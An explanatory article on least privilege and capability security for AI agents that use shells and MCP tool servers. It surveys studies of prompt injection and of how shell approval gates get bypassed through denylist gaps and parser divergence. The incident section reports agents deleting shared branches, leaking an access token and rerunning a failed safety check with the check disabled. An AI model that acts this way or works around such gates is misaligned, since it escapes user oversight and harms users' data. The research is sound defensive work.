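# Least Privilege and Capability Security for AI Agents That Use Shells and Third-Party Tool Servers

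## Least privilege, capabilities and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns some of the model's text into operations on files, databases and networks, and returns the results to the model. Access control, the part of computer security that governs which programs may do what to which resources, is decades older than such agents. Its best-known rule is least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the authority it needs for its current task. That rule is hard to apply to an agent because the most useful tools accept free text, and that text is often itself a program.

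### How an agent acts

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the model's input, and repeats the process until the model replies with only an answer. The model can affect things only through tool calls, so its tools determine what the agent can do.

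The shell, the program on a Unix-like system that reads commands and starts the programs they name, is the most general tool in common use. A shell tool may take only one argument, a command string that the model writes and the shell parses and runs. Because that string is code, it can start any installed program, feed the output of one program into another, and read or change any file that the shell's user account can. A tool that takes a database query is similar on a smaller scale, because the query is also code.

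Other tools come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search over a company's documents. An MCP host is the application that runs the agent and connects it to servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists clear security boundaries between these parts as a design aim. It also uses "capabilities" to mean the optional protocol features a program supports, which are unrelated to the access-control capabilities described below.

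Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Agent loops are vulnerable to it because the model receives the user's request and the fetched material as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates what the user asked for from what a stranger wrote. An attacker doesn't need an account on the user's machine, only a place to put text where the agent will read it. A cautious designer therefore assumes that any tool call might have been caused by an attacker, and works out what the call could do.

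### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason depends on malice, which makes the principle suit agents, since a model's mistake and a successful injection can produce the same command.

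Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles matter nearly as much here. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They argue that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block too much, which users soon report, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through unnoticed. "Complete mediation" requires checking every access to every object, and so reliably identifying the source of every request. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page fails that requirement because its requests may originate from the page rather than the user.

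Ordinary computers do not follow least privilege closely. Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) illustrates this with the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its own window, receive the player's input and perhaps save to one file. On the operating systems the paper surveyed, Solitaire ran with all of the user's authority and could have searched the user's email without breaking any rule of the system. The paper concluded that the access control model was at fault, since each operating system was working as specified. A shell that an agent starts under the user's account also has all of the user's authority, and its purpose is to run arbitrary programs.

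### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example of the confused deputy problem. It describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had altered the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX. Customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a privilege called the "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX.

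One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the place for debugging output. The compiler then requested that the operating system open that file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's license to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The access check succeeded because it tested the compiler's authority instead of the customer's. The compiler had authority over the billing file as a side effect of its authority over the statistics file. The customer had no such authority and supplied only a string, but the operating system had no record that the string came from the customer. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the person who invoked it and its own license, and its code could not specify which one a given request should use. A confused deputy is a program that someone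 leads into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them for reasons that apply well beyond compilers. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reason to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but SYSX did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some callers might have a legitimate right to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare's rule for when a program might open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". The staff also added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two, and kinds of authority that did not involve files.

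An agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It runs with the user's authority and takes in text from people who lack that authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that networks of agents will produce "confusable deputies at superhuman rates". An agent is also harder to secure than Hardy's compiler, which was fixed code with one dangerous argument. A model composes the whole call, and anything it has read can influence any part of it.

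### Access control lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system recorded authority by identity, as most systems still do. The common form is the access control list, which names the users or groups allowed to use a resource. The system checks this list when a request arrives. The alternative, the capability, dates from 1966. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word that year in a design for a hypothetical operating system. In their design, each computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object and specified the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, and a program used an entry by giving its position in the list.

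A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specified access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder described one way to prevent forgery. Every word of memory has an extra bit that, when on, marks the word as a capability. Only special instructions can turn the bit on, and every ordinary store instruction turns it off, so a program cannot create a capability by writing arbitrary numbers into memory.

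Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although textbooks have often presented them that way. In a table with programs down the side and resources across the top, an access control list is a column and a capability list is a row, so both seem to hold the same facts. They argue that this static table leaves out how programs refer to resources and how the entries change. Under access control lists, a program must first name a resource in a shared namespace, and its authority comes separately, from its identity. In practice, these lists also identify user accounts, so every program a person starts has the same rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights.

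A program has ambient authority when it can use a resource merely by naming it, because of who the program runs as. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential and does not choose which of its powers to use. Hardy's compiler could not keep its two authorities apart because both were ambient.

Hardy's solution gave the compiler a capability for only the statistics file and had the customer supply a capability for the debugging output instead of a file name. The compiter then writes each output using the capability it received for that purpose. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the compiler does not need to check the customer's permissions. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* show the same solution using standard Unix features. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler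 a file descriptor, which is the number a process uses to refer to an open file. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors to be nearly capabilities. Programs pass them to each other over channels governed by an access control list.

Saltzer and Schroeder admired the efficiency and simplicity of capabilities but identified three drawbacks: an owner cannot easily revoke a grant, the recipient can pass copies to others without asking, and no one can readily list everyone with access. Access control lists reduce all three problems. They thought the best compromise was to confine freely copied capabilities to the lowest layer of a system, with access control lists above. Hardy disagreed. He argued that capabilities had to be the foundation, and that some systems that mixed the two "suffered more from the combined disadvantages" than they gained.

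Capabilities also fail to prevent some confused deputy attacks. Combining the designation of a resource with the authorization to use it may be necessary to remove the possibility of confusion, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, which concerns agents, holds, but it is not sufficient. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and showed that a capability system can fail to meet it. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the target, but not all those in which the designation is implicit. For example, a deputy may properly hold references to two files and choose which one to change according to a number its caller sends. The caller then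 controls which file changes without passing a file name or a capability.

An agent that picks one of its own tools because of a sentence on a web page is in much the same situation. Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities rule out every attack under certain restrictions on programs, but conceded that these restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes. They got further by tracking provenance, which is the source a value came from. Tracking only direct copying of values let them loosen the restrictions, and also tracking how values influence the program's choices let them remove the restrictions entirely. Capabilities can therefore limit what a misled agent could do, but its choice among the remaining actions needs some other protection.

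### How a program obtains a reference

An object-capability design applies the idea throughout a system. Programs consist of objects, each a bundle of code and stored references, and an object can affect the world only by sending messages through references it has received. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists four ways for an object A to end up connected to another:

- By initial conditions: A already holds a reference to B when the system starts.
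- By parenthood: A creates B, and at that moment holds the only reference to B.
- By endowment: A creates B and equips it with some of the references A already holds.
- By introduction: A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message that contains the reference to C.

These are the only four ways, so learning or guessing a name does not give an object access. Two groups of objects with no path between them can never become connected, because no object can introduce them. An engineer can put an upper limit on what a program might ever reach by tracing references from its starting point, without reading the program's code. In an agent, a component that starts with one document and no network connection could not acquire a connection later, whatever the document contained, unless another component gave it one.

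The argument holds only if objects can interact solely through references they were given. Miller and Shapiro noted that C++ lets a program convert an integer into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference, and that Java objects can communicate through shared global variables without holding references to each other. Several modern languages and language subsets remove such features for this reason.

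Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of a capability. For example, a program with a read-write reference can create an object that forwards only read requests, and share a reference to that object instead. Revocation also uses a forwarding object, a technique that Miller and Shapiro credit to David Redell's 1974 work. If a program called Alice wants to lend a program called Bob access to a third program, Carol, Alice creates a forwarder that relays messages to Carol and a switch that controls the forwarder. Alice gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. When Alice uses the switch, the forwarder drops its reference to Carol and stops working for Bob and anyone Bob has passed it to.

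This answers the objection that capabilities can't be revoked, provided that Alice set it up before making the grant and that Carol never gives out a direct reference to herself. It does little for auditing. Saltzer and Schroeder had already judged that Redell's proposal helped only slightly in finding out who holds which capabilities.

### Permission and authority

Miller uses "permission" to mean the actions a program may perform directly on the objects it holds references to. "Authority" covers all the effects a program can cause, including those it causes through other programs. Miller and Shapiro explained the difference with a password file that Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. Because Alice is willing to send Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission, and an inspector who looked only at permissions would miss this.

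The forwarder example shows that authority can change while permission stays the same. After Alice uses the switch, Bob still has permission to send messages to the forwarder but no longer has authority over Carol. Miller and Shapiro therefore found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle asks for least permission or least authority, and considered the difference "enormous".

For agents, the second reading is the one that matters. An agent may have permission to call only one MCP server, but if that server holds its own credentials for a company's mail system, the agent's authority includes whatever the server will do with the mail when called.

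Authority is harder to calculate than permission, because it depends on how the programs in between behave. Miller and Shapiro distinguished two ways to estimate it. The first uses only the arrangement of references and assumes that every program will do the worst its references allow. They advised this for potential adversaries. The second also uses the known behavior of some programs, such as a forwarder whose few lines of code anyone can read. It gives a tighter limit, and they advised it for components one has reason to trust. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and the limits on them. A language model that reads strangers' text should be treated as a potential adversary, however well it usually behaves. The second estimate can be used for short, fixed programs placed between the model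 and its resources, if there is reason to trust them.

### A word counter, twice

The following harmless example illustrates these distinctions and is based on Miller and Shapiro's comparison of two Unix programs, one that receives file names and one that receives files already open. Suppose a user wants to count the words in a report and has a small program that does this.

In the first arrangement, the user gives the counting program the report's file name. The program has to open the file itself, so it must run with authority to open any file the user might name, and the system doesn't restrict it to the one the user meant. In the second arrangement, the user's own software opens the report for reading and passes the open handle to the program. The program has no other access and can reply only by returning a number.

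| Could the program... | Given a file name, under the user's account | Given only a read-only handle |
|---|---|---|
| read the report? | Yes | Yes |
| read the user's other files? | Yes, any the user can read | No |
| change or delete the report? | Yes, if the user can | No |
| send the text over the network? | Yes, if the account has network access | No |
| return a wrong count? | Yes | Yes |

A correct counter behaves identically in both columns, so ordinary testing would not distinguish the two arrangements. They differ when the counter has a bug or someone has tampered with it. As the last row shows, least privilege limits what a program can access but does not ensure that its answers are true. A malicious counter could even encode a little of the report in the number it returns.

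The right-hand column also applies only if someone has removed the program's ambient authority. On an ordinary Unix system, a program that receives an open file still runs under the user's account and can open other files by name. Miller and Shapiro noted that the second program in their own example had the user's full authority, though it did not need it.

### Names inside strings

The handle in the second arrangement is something the operating system keeps track of, and text cannot contain it. A language model produces only text, so its command strings can refer to files, servers and accounts only by name. These names carry no authority, so the shell that receives a string has to look up each name and open what it finds using only its own authority.

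That recreates the arrangement at Tymshare, in which one party supplies the designation and another supplies the power. It is worse in one respect, because a command string mixes the parts the user asked for with the parts a web page suggested, and the shell has no record of which is which. Hardy's compiler at least received the customer's file name as a separate argument.

A designer could try to put the authority into the string itself, by making the name so long and random that only those who have received it could know it. Miller and colleagues call these password capability systems. But such a capability can go anywhere text can. This now matters in practice for MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, and that a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which comes back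 as an ordinary tool argument. If the server accepts possession of the handle as proof of the right to use it, anyone who obtains the text obtains the access. Otherwise the handle is only a name, and the server must establish some other way who is asking and what they may do, then act with its own authority.

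## Approval rules that read the text of a shell command

A shell runs any command with the user's full authority, so makers of coding agents usually put an approval gate in front of it. The gate reads each proposed command and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An approved command still runs with the user's full authority, so the gate's protection depends on how well it can predict from the text what the command will do.

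### Deny, allow or ask

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual gate as three lists. The gate first checks the command against a denylist of commands the agent must never run, such as those that destroy files or reveal secrets, and refuses any match. It then checks an allowlist of commands that may run without a question, such as reading an ordinary file. Everything else falls on the ask list, which nobody needs to write out. An evaluator, usually the user but in some newer products a second language model, decides those cases one at a time.

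Users can normally edit the denylist and the allowlist. Some agents also let them add a command to the allowlist during a task, so they don't have to approve it again.

The ask list follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because any command that nobody foresaw triggers a question. A denylist instead lets through any command its author forgot, but that command must still match the allowlist or get the evaluator's approval before it runs. A gap in the denylist is therefore serious only if the allowlist is broad or the evaluator is careless. Chen and Lin think evaluators are careless, so they call the denylist the "load-bearing component" of the design.

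### How people answer the questions

Their main evidence is that users accept 93% of requests. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The engineering article says that so many questions lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

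The 93% figure is often cited as stronger evidence than it is. Anthropic doesn't state the period or sample size, or estimate how many of the requests were dangerous. If nearly all the requests were harmless, careful users would also have accepted nearly all of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It puts the acceptance rate at 97%, but the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do refuse some kinds of request. It also describes an experiment in which the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

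The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these approval requests. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests increased.

Users also exempt commands from approval. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a programming-language interpreter, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any program it is given. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

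### A model as the evaluator

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model answers the approval prompts. It launched as a preview in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the second model to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they can contain injected instructions. Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, though Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

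The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes does not authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

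The judge did much better than the testers on the same dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them. Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Strengthening the judge reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of the judge's effectiveness, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a judge.

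### Denylists with gaps

Chen and Lin set out to measure how often a denylist blocks what its author meant to block. Denylist authors rarely write down their intentions, so Chen and Lin inferred them from the rules.

A deny rule, in their definition, is a test that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false. A denylist is a set of such rules, and it blocks a command if any rule returns true. The test applies only to the written form of the command. What the command does is an operation, which they define as a function from one state of the computer to another, for instance from the state in which a certain file exists to the state in which it does not. If *L* is a denylist and *o* an operation, then:

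- *L* blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o*.
- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks every command on the machine that performs *o*.
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks at least one such command and misses at least one other.

Someone who forbids one way of deleting a file probably wants to prevent the deletion. Operations that no rule touches do not count against the list, since its author may have left them unrestricted on purpose. Inferring a broader aim can still be unfair to an author who objected only to one particular command.

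The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. It leaves out network operations, which would have required simulated servers.

To find the gaps, Chen and Lin built a system called ShellSieve. For each program on a standard Debian Linux installation, a language model reads the documentation and proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of the seven operations. ShellSieve then runs the proposal in a sandbox on a prepared file. For reading, it checks whether a random token planted in the file appears in the output, and for deletion it checks whether the file is gone. If a proposal fails, ShellSieve returns it to the model with the error message, for up to five repairs. Applying the same procedure to the commands on a denylist shows which operations the list blocks.

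Running each proposal rules out those that rely on program features that don't exist. It doesn't find ways of performing an operation that the model did not propose, so the true number of gaps is probably higher.

Chen and Lin applied the system to 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each of seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. Of all the lists, 1,629 came from projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, and only 11 from projects with 1,000 or more. The most popular projects had the lowest rates of incomplete blocking for four of the operations, but every popularity group had a rate of at least 44.4% for every operation. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a denylist that one agent's developers maintain and ship with it.

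These failures occur even when the gate matches text against its rules perfectly, because they come only from what the lists omit. Any bug in the matching would cause more failures.

#### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why denylists miss programs and accepted two. The first is that people who write denylists don't know about less common programs. Rarer programs, as measured by a public ranking of how many Debian systems have each program installed, were more likely to get past a denylist, although the ranking made almost no difference for deletion. The second is that people knowingly leave versatile programs off the list because they have legitimate uses. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one.

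The evidence for versatility is less direct than it looks. A program that can perform three operations has three chances to get past a list, so it would score higher even if no author had left it off deliberately. Only the authors could say whether they did.

They rejected the third explanation, that authors overlook programs whose relevant ability is hidden, because gaps were far more common among programs whose short community-written guide mentions the operation (40.1%) than among the rest (5.7%). This comparison has a similar weakness, since many programs in the second group presumably cannot perform the operation at all. It still shows that many of the missed commands are documented in these short guides.

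#### The work of completing a list

The table gives the number of commands that an author would have to add to block each operation fully on the Debian system.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
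| Change ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The average of 217 is for reading alone. A list would need 180 more commands on average, and 603 in the worst case, to fully block every operation it already tries to block. This average is lower, presumably because many lists do not try to block reading.

Hardy rejected the same kind of repair for the Tymshare compiler, and a denylist likewise needs revising whenever someone installs a new program. Refusing all 217 commands outright would also block many ordinary tools.

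### Two readings of one command

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested the matching that Chen and Lin assumed was reliable. Public advisories already suggested that it often fails. Between July 2025 and October 2026, Li counted 171 advisories describing ways around shell approval: 58 in ten mainstream coding agents and 113 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects language models to a user's computer and messaging accounts. These counts depend on how closely researchers have examined each product as well as how many flaws it has, so they are a poor basis for ranking the products.

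Li studied eight coding agents in production use. In all eight, a checker splits the command string into separate commands and compares them with the rules. If the checker allows them, the agent passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. If the shell parses the string differently, it may run something other than what the checker approved.

ParseGap compares a checker's verdict on a command with what the command does when it runs. For each test string, it records the verdict of the vendor's unmodified checker. It also runs the string in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container with no network, and records which programs start and which files change. A violation occurs when the checker allows a string whose effects break the policy. Li counted only strings that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, so that malformed or harmless text could not distort the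 rates.

The main policy was read-only. It allowed a set of common programs for inspecting files, but forbade any lasting change to a file and the launch of any other program. The study did not consider leaks, so a command that only read a private file outside the project would not count as a violation.

Li sorts most of the violations by where the verdict and the effects part company:

- **Parse divergence:** the checker and the shell divide the text into different commands or words, and the checker allows it because of that difference.
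- **Utility divergence:** the checker and the shell agree on the commands, but an allowed program has a forbidden effect because of its arguments, or because of settings or output redirections written alongside it.
- **Confinement divergence:** the gate's decision changes the sandbox in which the command runs, and a forbidden effect occurs that the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented.

Better parsers reduce the first kind. On 405 strings that combined features of shell grammar, the checkers allowed from 1.5% to 55.8%. Even the good ones had faults. One fault, in an open-source parsing library that two of the agents share, kept a second command from being checked against any rule.

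Utility divergence was much more common. On 55 cases built only from allowed programs, the checkers let through between 9 and 47, and six of the eight let through at least 39. This happens because programs that people think of as tools for viewing text often do other things. Some accept the name of an output file, as Hardy's compiler did, and others can start a second program. The checker with the lowest rate on the grammar test had fifteen hand-written checks for particular programs, and it still allowed 20 of the 55 cases.

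Li found confinement divergence in one agent. Its read-only sandbox, tested alone, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 utility cases. But when a command matched the user's allow rules, the agent ran it without the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 cases bypassed the sandbox this way. A user who wrote a rule to avoid a few approval prompts would have unknowingly turned off the stronger protection for matching commands.

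Li traced the failures to 17 root causes, including 15 defects and two permissive default settings. Li reported the new defects to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and gave them 90 days before publishing the details. The rates are for versions from that month, and vendors may have fixed some of the defects since. Development had already stopped on two of the eight projects, so their maintainers may never fix theirs.

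### Trials with real models

A checker's mistake matters only if an agent will issue the misjudged command, so Li ran the complete products with two current models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Seven of the eight agents had restrictions in force, such as an allowlist, a denylist or a read-only mode. Under those restrictions, the forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the OpenAI model and in 24 of 33 with the DeepSeek model.

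Li paired the trials with 56 controls, in which each product had to allow a harmless command or stop a plainly forbidden one. All 56 came out as expected, so the gates were working. But they rarely stopped the commands chosen to get past them. The DeepSeek model's attempts to get past the gates failed nine times. In six of these, the model declined to issue any command, and in two it reworded the command in a way that made the gate ask for approval. A gate stopped the original command in the remaining one, and also in the OpenAI model's only failure.

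These trials show that a forbidden effect is possible in the finished product. They do not measure how often attacks occur or succeed in ordinary use, because Li asked the models directly to run the test commands. In a smaller set of trials that more closely resembled an attack, Li put the instructions in a project file that the agent would read. On two of the agents, the OpenAI model produced the forbidden effect in 9 of 9 such trials and the DeepSeek model in 3 of 9.

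### What the text cannot settle

OpenClaw's record suggests that many of these failures share a cause. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories from the first months of 2026 and places 77 of them in the layer that decides which commands may run. It examines three closely, which the developers had fixed separately as unrelated bugs. All three arose from the assumption that a gate can determine a command's "security-relevant identity" by analyzing its text. That identity includes how the shell divides the text, which program finally runs and which options take effect, and the text does not reliably reveal any of these.

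One response is to trust a command's text only when it has a single possible reading. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design rules for the software that surrounds a model, Joshi (2026) proposes that a gate should let a command run without asking the user only if the gate parses it exactly as the shell will. Under this rule, the user is asked more often. Joshi's own product does not yet meet it.

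In Li's measurements, the checkers that wrongly allowed the fewest commands also asked about the most harmless ones. Four checkers asked about fewer than 4% of 161 harmless read-only commands, but they wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only. Two stricter checkers wrongly allowed only 2 of the 316, but they asked about 17% and 23% of the harmless ones. Every extra question adds to the fatigue that makes users' answers unreliable. Li's remedy, ShellPlan, executes the plan it has checked instead of handing the text to a shell, which would interpret it a second time.

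Even a perfect reading of a command would not reveal the code that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the same standard command in two workspaces, but in one of them the project's build instructions delete the source code and its history as well as the old build files. An approval rule that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

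Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 682 coding tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to harm, through injected instructions, the agent's own mistakes or a request that was itself dangerous. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With five existing systems that decide from text, including rule-based checkers and language models, between 14.8% and 18.8% did. Changing the agent's model made a larger difference than adding any of these systems. A second model, also run without approval, caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks.

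They then built 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a project's own tool. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks under the five text-based systems, compared with 71.6% when there was no approval step. Each system ran each task only once, so small differences mean little, but no text-based system came close to solving the problem.

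Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter check, in which a language model read the whole conversation and the proposed command. This reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Their system, Caper, supplies the missing information. It takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox with no network, and gives the judging model a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. On the 682 earlier tasks, harm still occurred in 6.7%.

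Caper can undo changes only inside the sandbox, so it has to keep the command off the network during the trial run. A program might also behave well while being observed and do damage later. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it.

### The case for having a gate anyway

Most dangerous commands do not come from an attacker who has studied the rules. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases in which a model went too far while trying to help: one agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

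A gate works better against this kind of error than against an attack. A mistaken agent has no reason to look for an obscure command, and the programs that denylists miss tend to be less common. A list covering the usual ways of deleting files should therefore catch most accidental deletions, even if it fails Chen and Lin's test of completeness. Li's control trials support this, since the gates reliably stopped forbidden commands in their plain form.

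The distinction is imperfect, because an agent may try to get around an obstacle without any attacker's help. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a safety check before a software release and tried again with the check turned off. Auto mode returns each refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, it hands decisions back to the user.

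Evidence from real use favors an attentive evaluator. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their work may explain part of the gap.

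Rule-based gates also add little delay. In one of Li's benchmarks, such a gate added about two milliseconds to a typical task, while a remote language model acting as judge added about six seconds. The larger drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, the agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks with no approval step and between 44.0% and 53.1% with the text-based systems, partly because it more often declined or stopped to ask the user. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

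## Checked plans and typed actions in place of shell text

A gate that passes approved text to a shell is reliable only if the shell parses the text the same way the gate did. One way to reduce the risk of a mismatch while keeping the shell is to give the gate two parsers. In the version Joshi describes, a strict parser decides what may run without confirmation, and a permissive one looks for anything a deny rule might cover, because a single parser cannot be both exact and broad. A mismatch is still possible because the shell parses the text again afterwards.

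Two designs from late 2026 try to avoid that last reading. Li's ShellPlan converts the command string into a plan, checks the plan and runs it directly. The gate in Jing's *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) checks a typed action, a record with fixed fields for the operation and its targets.

### How ShellPlan checks a command

ShellPlan accepts only a subset of Bash. It compiles each command string once, producing a plan in the form of a tree, or prompts the user if the string falls outside that subset. The leaves are single commands, and the branches are the ways Bash joins them, such as running one after another or feeding the output of one into the next. Each leaf holds a program name, its arguments, any variables set for that command alone, and any files used for redirected input or output. The program name must appear literally in the string, so it cannot be computed at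 run time. A command nested inside another becomes a smaller plan within the larger one and follows the same rules.

ShellPlan then compares each program's arguments with a specification that lists the permitted options, their values and the number of file names the program may receive. It refers anything unlisted to the user. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to arguments, and the check matters as much as removing the shell. An early prototype without specifications still allowed 32 of the 55 test cases in which a permitted program does something forbidden through its arguments, while the finished version allows none.

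The specifications cover 20 utilities, mostly programs for viewing and searching files, plus the read-only parts of Git. Git needs an extra check because a repository's configuration can name programs for Git to run. ShellPlan reads that configuration first and continues only if every setting is on an allowlist. It also requires every program file to be outside the workspace, so a project cannot supply its own version of a standard tool.

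Under a read-only policy, a command may redirect output only to the null device, which discards it. If the policy allows writing, ShellPlan checks the target again as it opens the file, in case something has replaced a directory since the approval. Li tested this in 1,000 rounds in which another process kept swapping a directory for a link that led out of the workspace. Nothing was written outside the workspace, although 741 rounds ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle cleanly.

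### One command from text to process

Suppose an agent proposes `wc -l notes.txt`, the usual Unix command for counting the lines of a file.

1. ShellPlan compiles the string into a plan with one leaf. The program is `wc`, the arguments are `-l` and `notes.txt`, and there are no variables or redirections.
2. It checks that the policy allows `wc` and that the specification for `wc` permits these arguments.
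3. It replaces any variables and wildcards with their values. This command has none. If the agent had used a wildcard to count the lines of several files, ShellPlan would now know their names and would check the arguments again.
4. It finds the program file, confirms that it is outside the workspace, and asks the operating system to start it with a list of three strings: `wc`, `-l` and `notes.txt`. No shell starts, so nothing parses the original text a second time.

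If the text had hidden a second command, the plan would have had a second leaf, and ShellPlan would have checked that leaf against the policy too.

The counting program still runs under the user's account and opens the file by name, as in the first arrangement of the earlier word-counter example. ShellPlan checks the request but does not remove the program's ambient authority. Li's guarantees also do not cover leaks, so an approved command can still read a private file elsewhere on the machine.

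### The two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves a single-interpretation theorem about the processes that ShellPlan itself starts. ShellPlan starts none of a command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets unless it approves the command. If it does, every process it starts is either a step of the approved plan that has passed the run-time checks or one of a few fixed, read-only probes, such as the one that reads Git's configuration. No part of the original command string reaches a shell. The proof is by induction on the height of the plan, since a nested plan is always smaller than the one around it.

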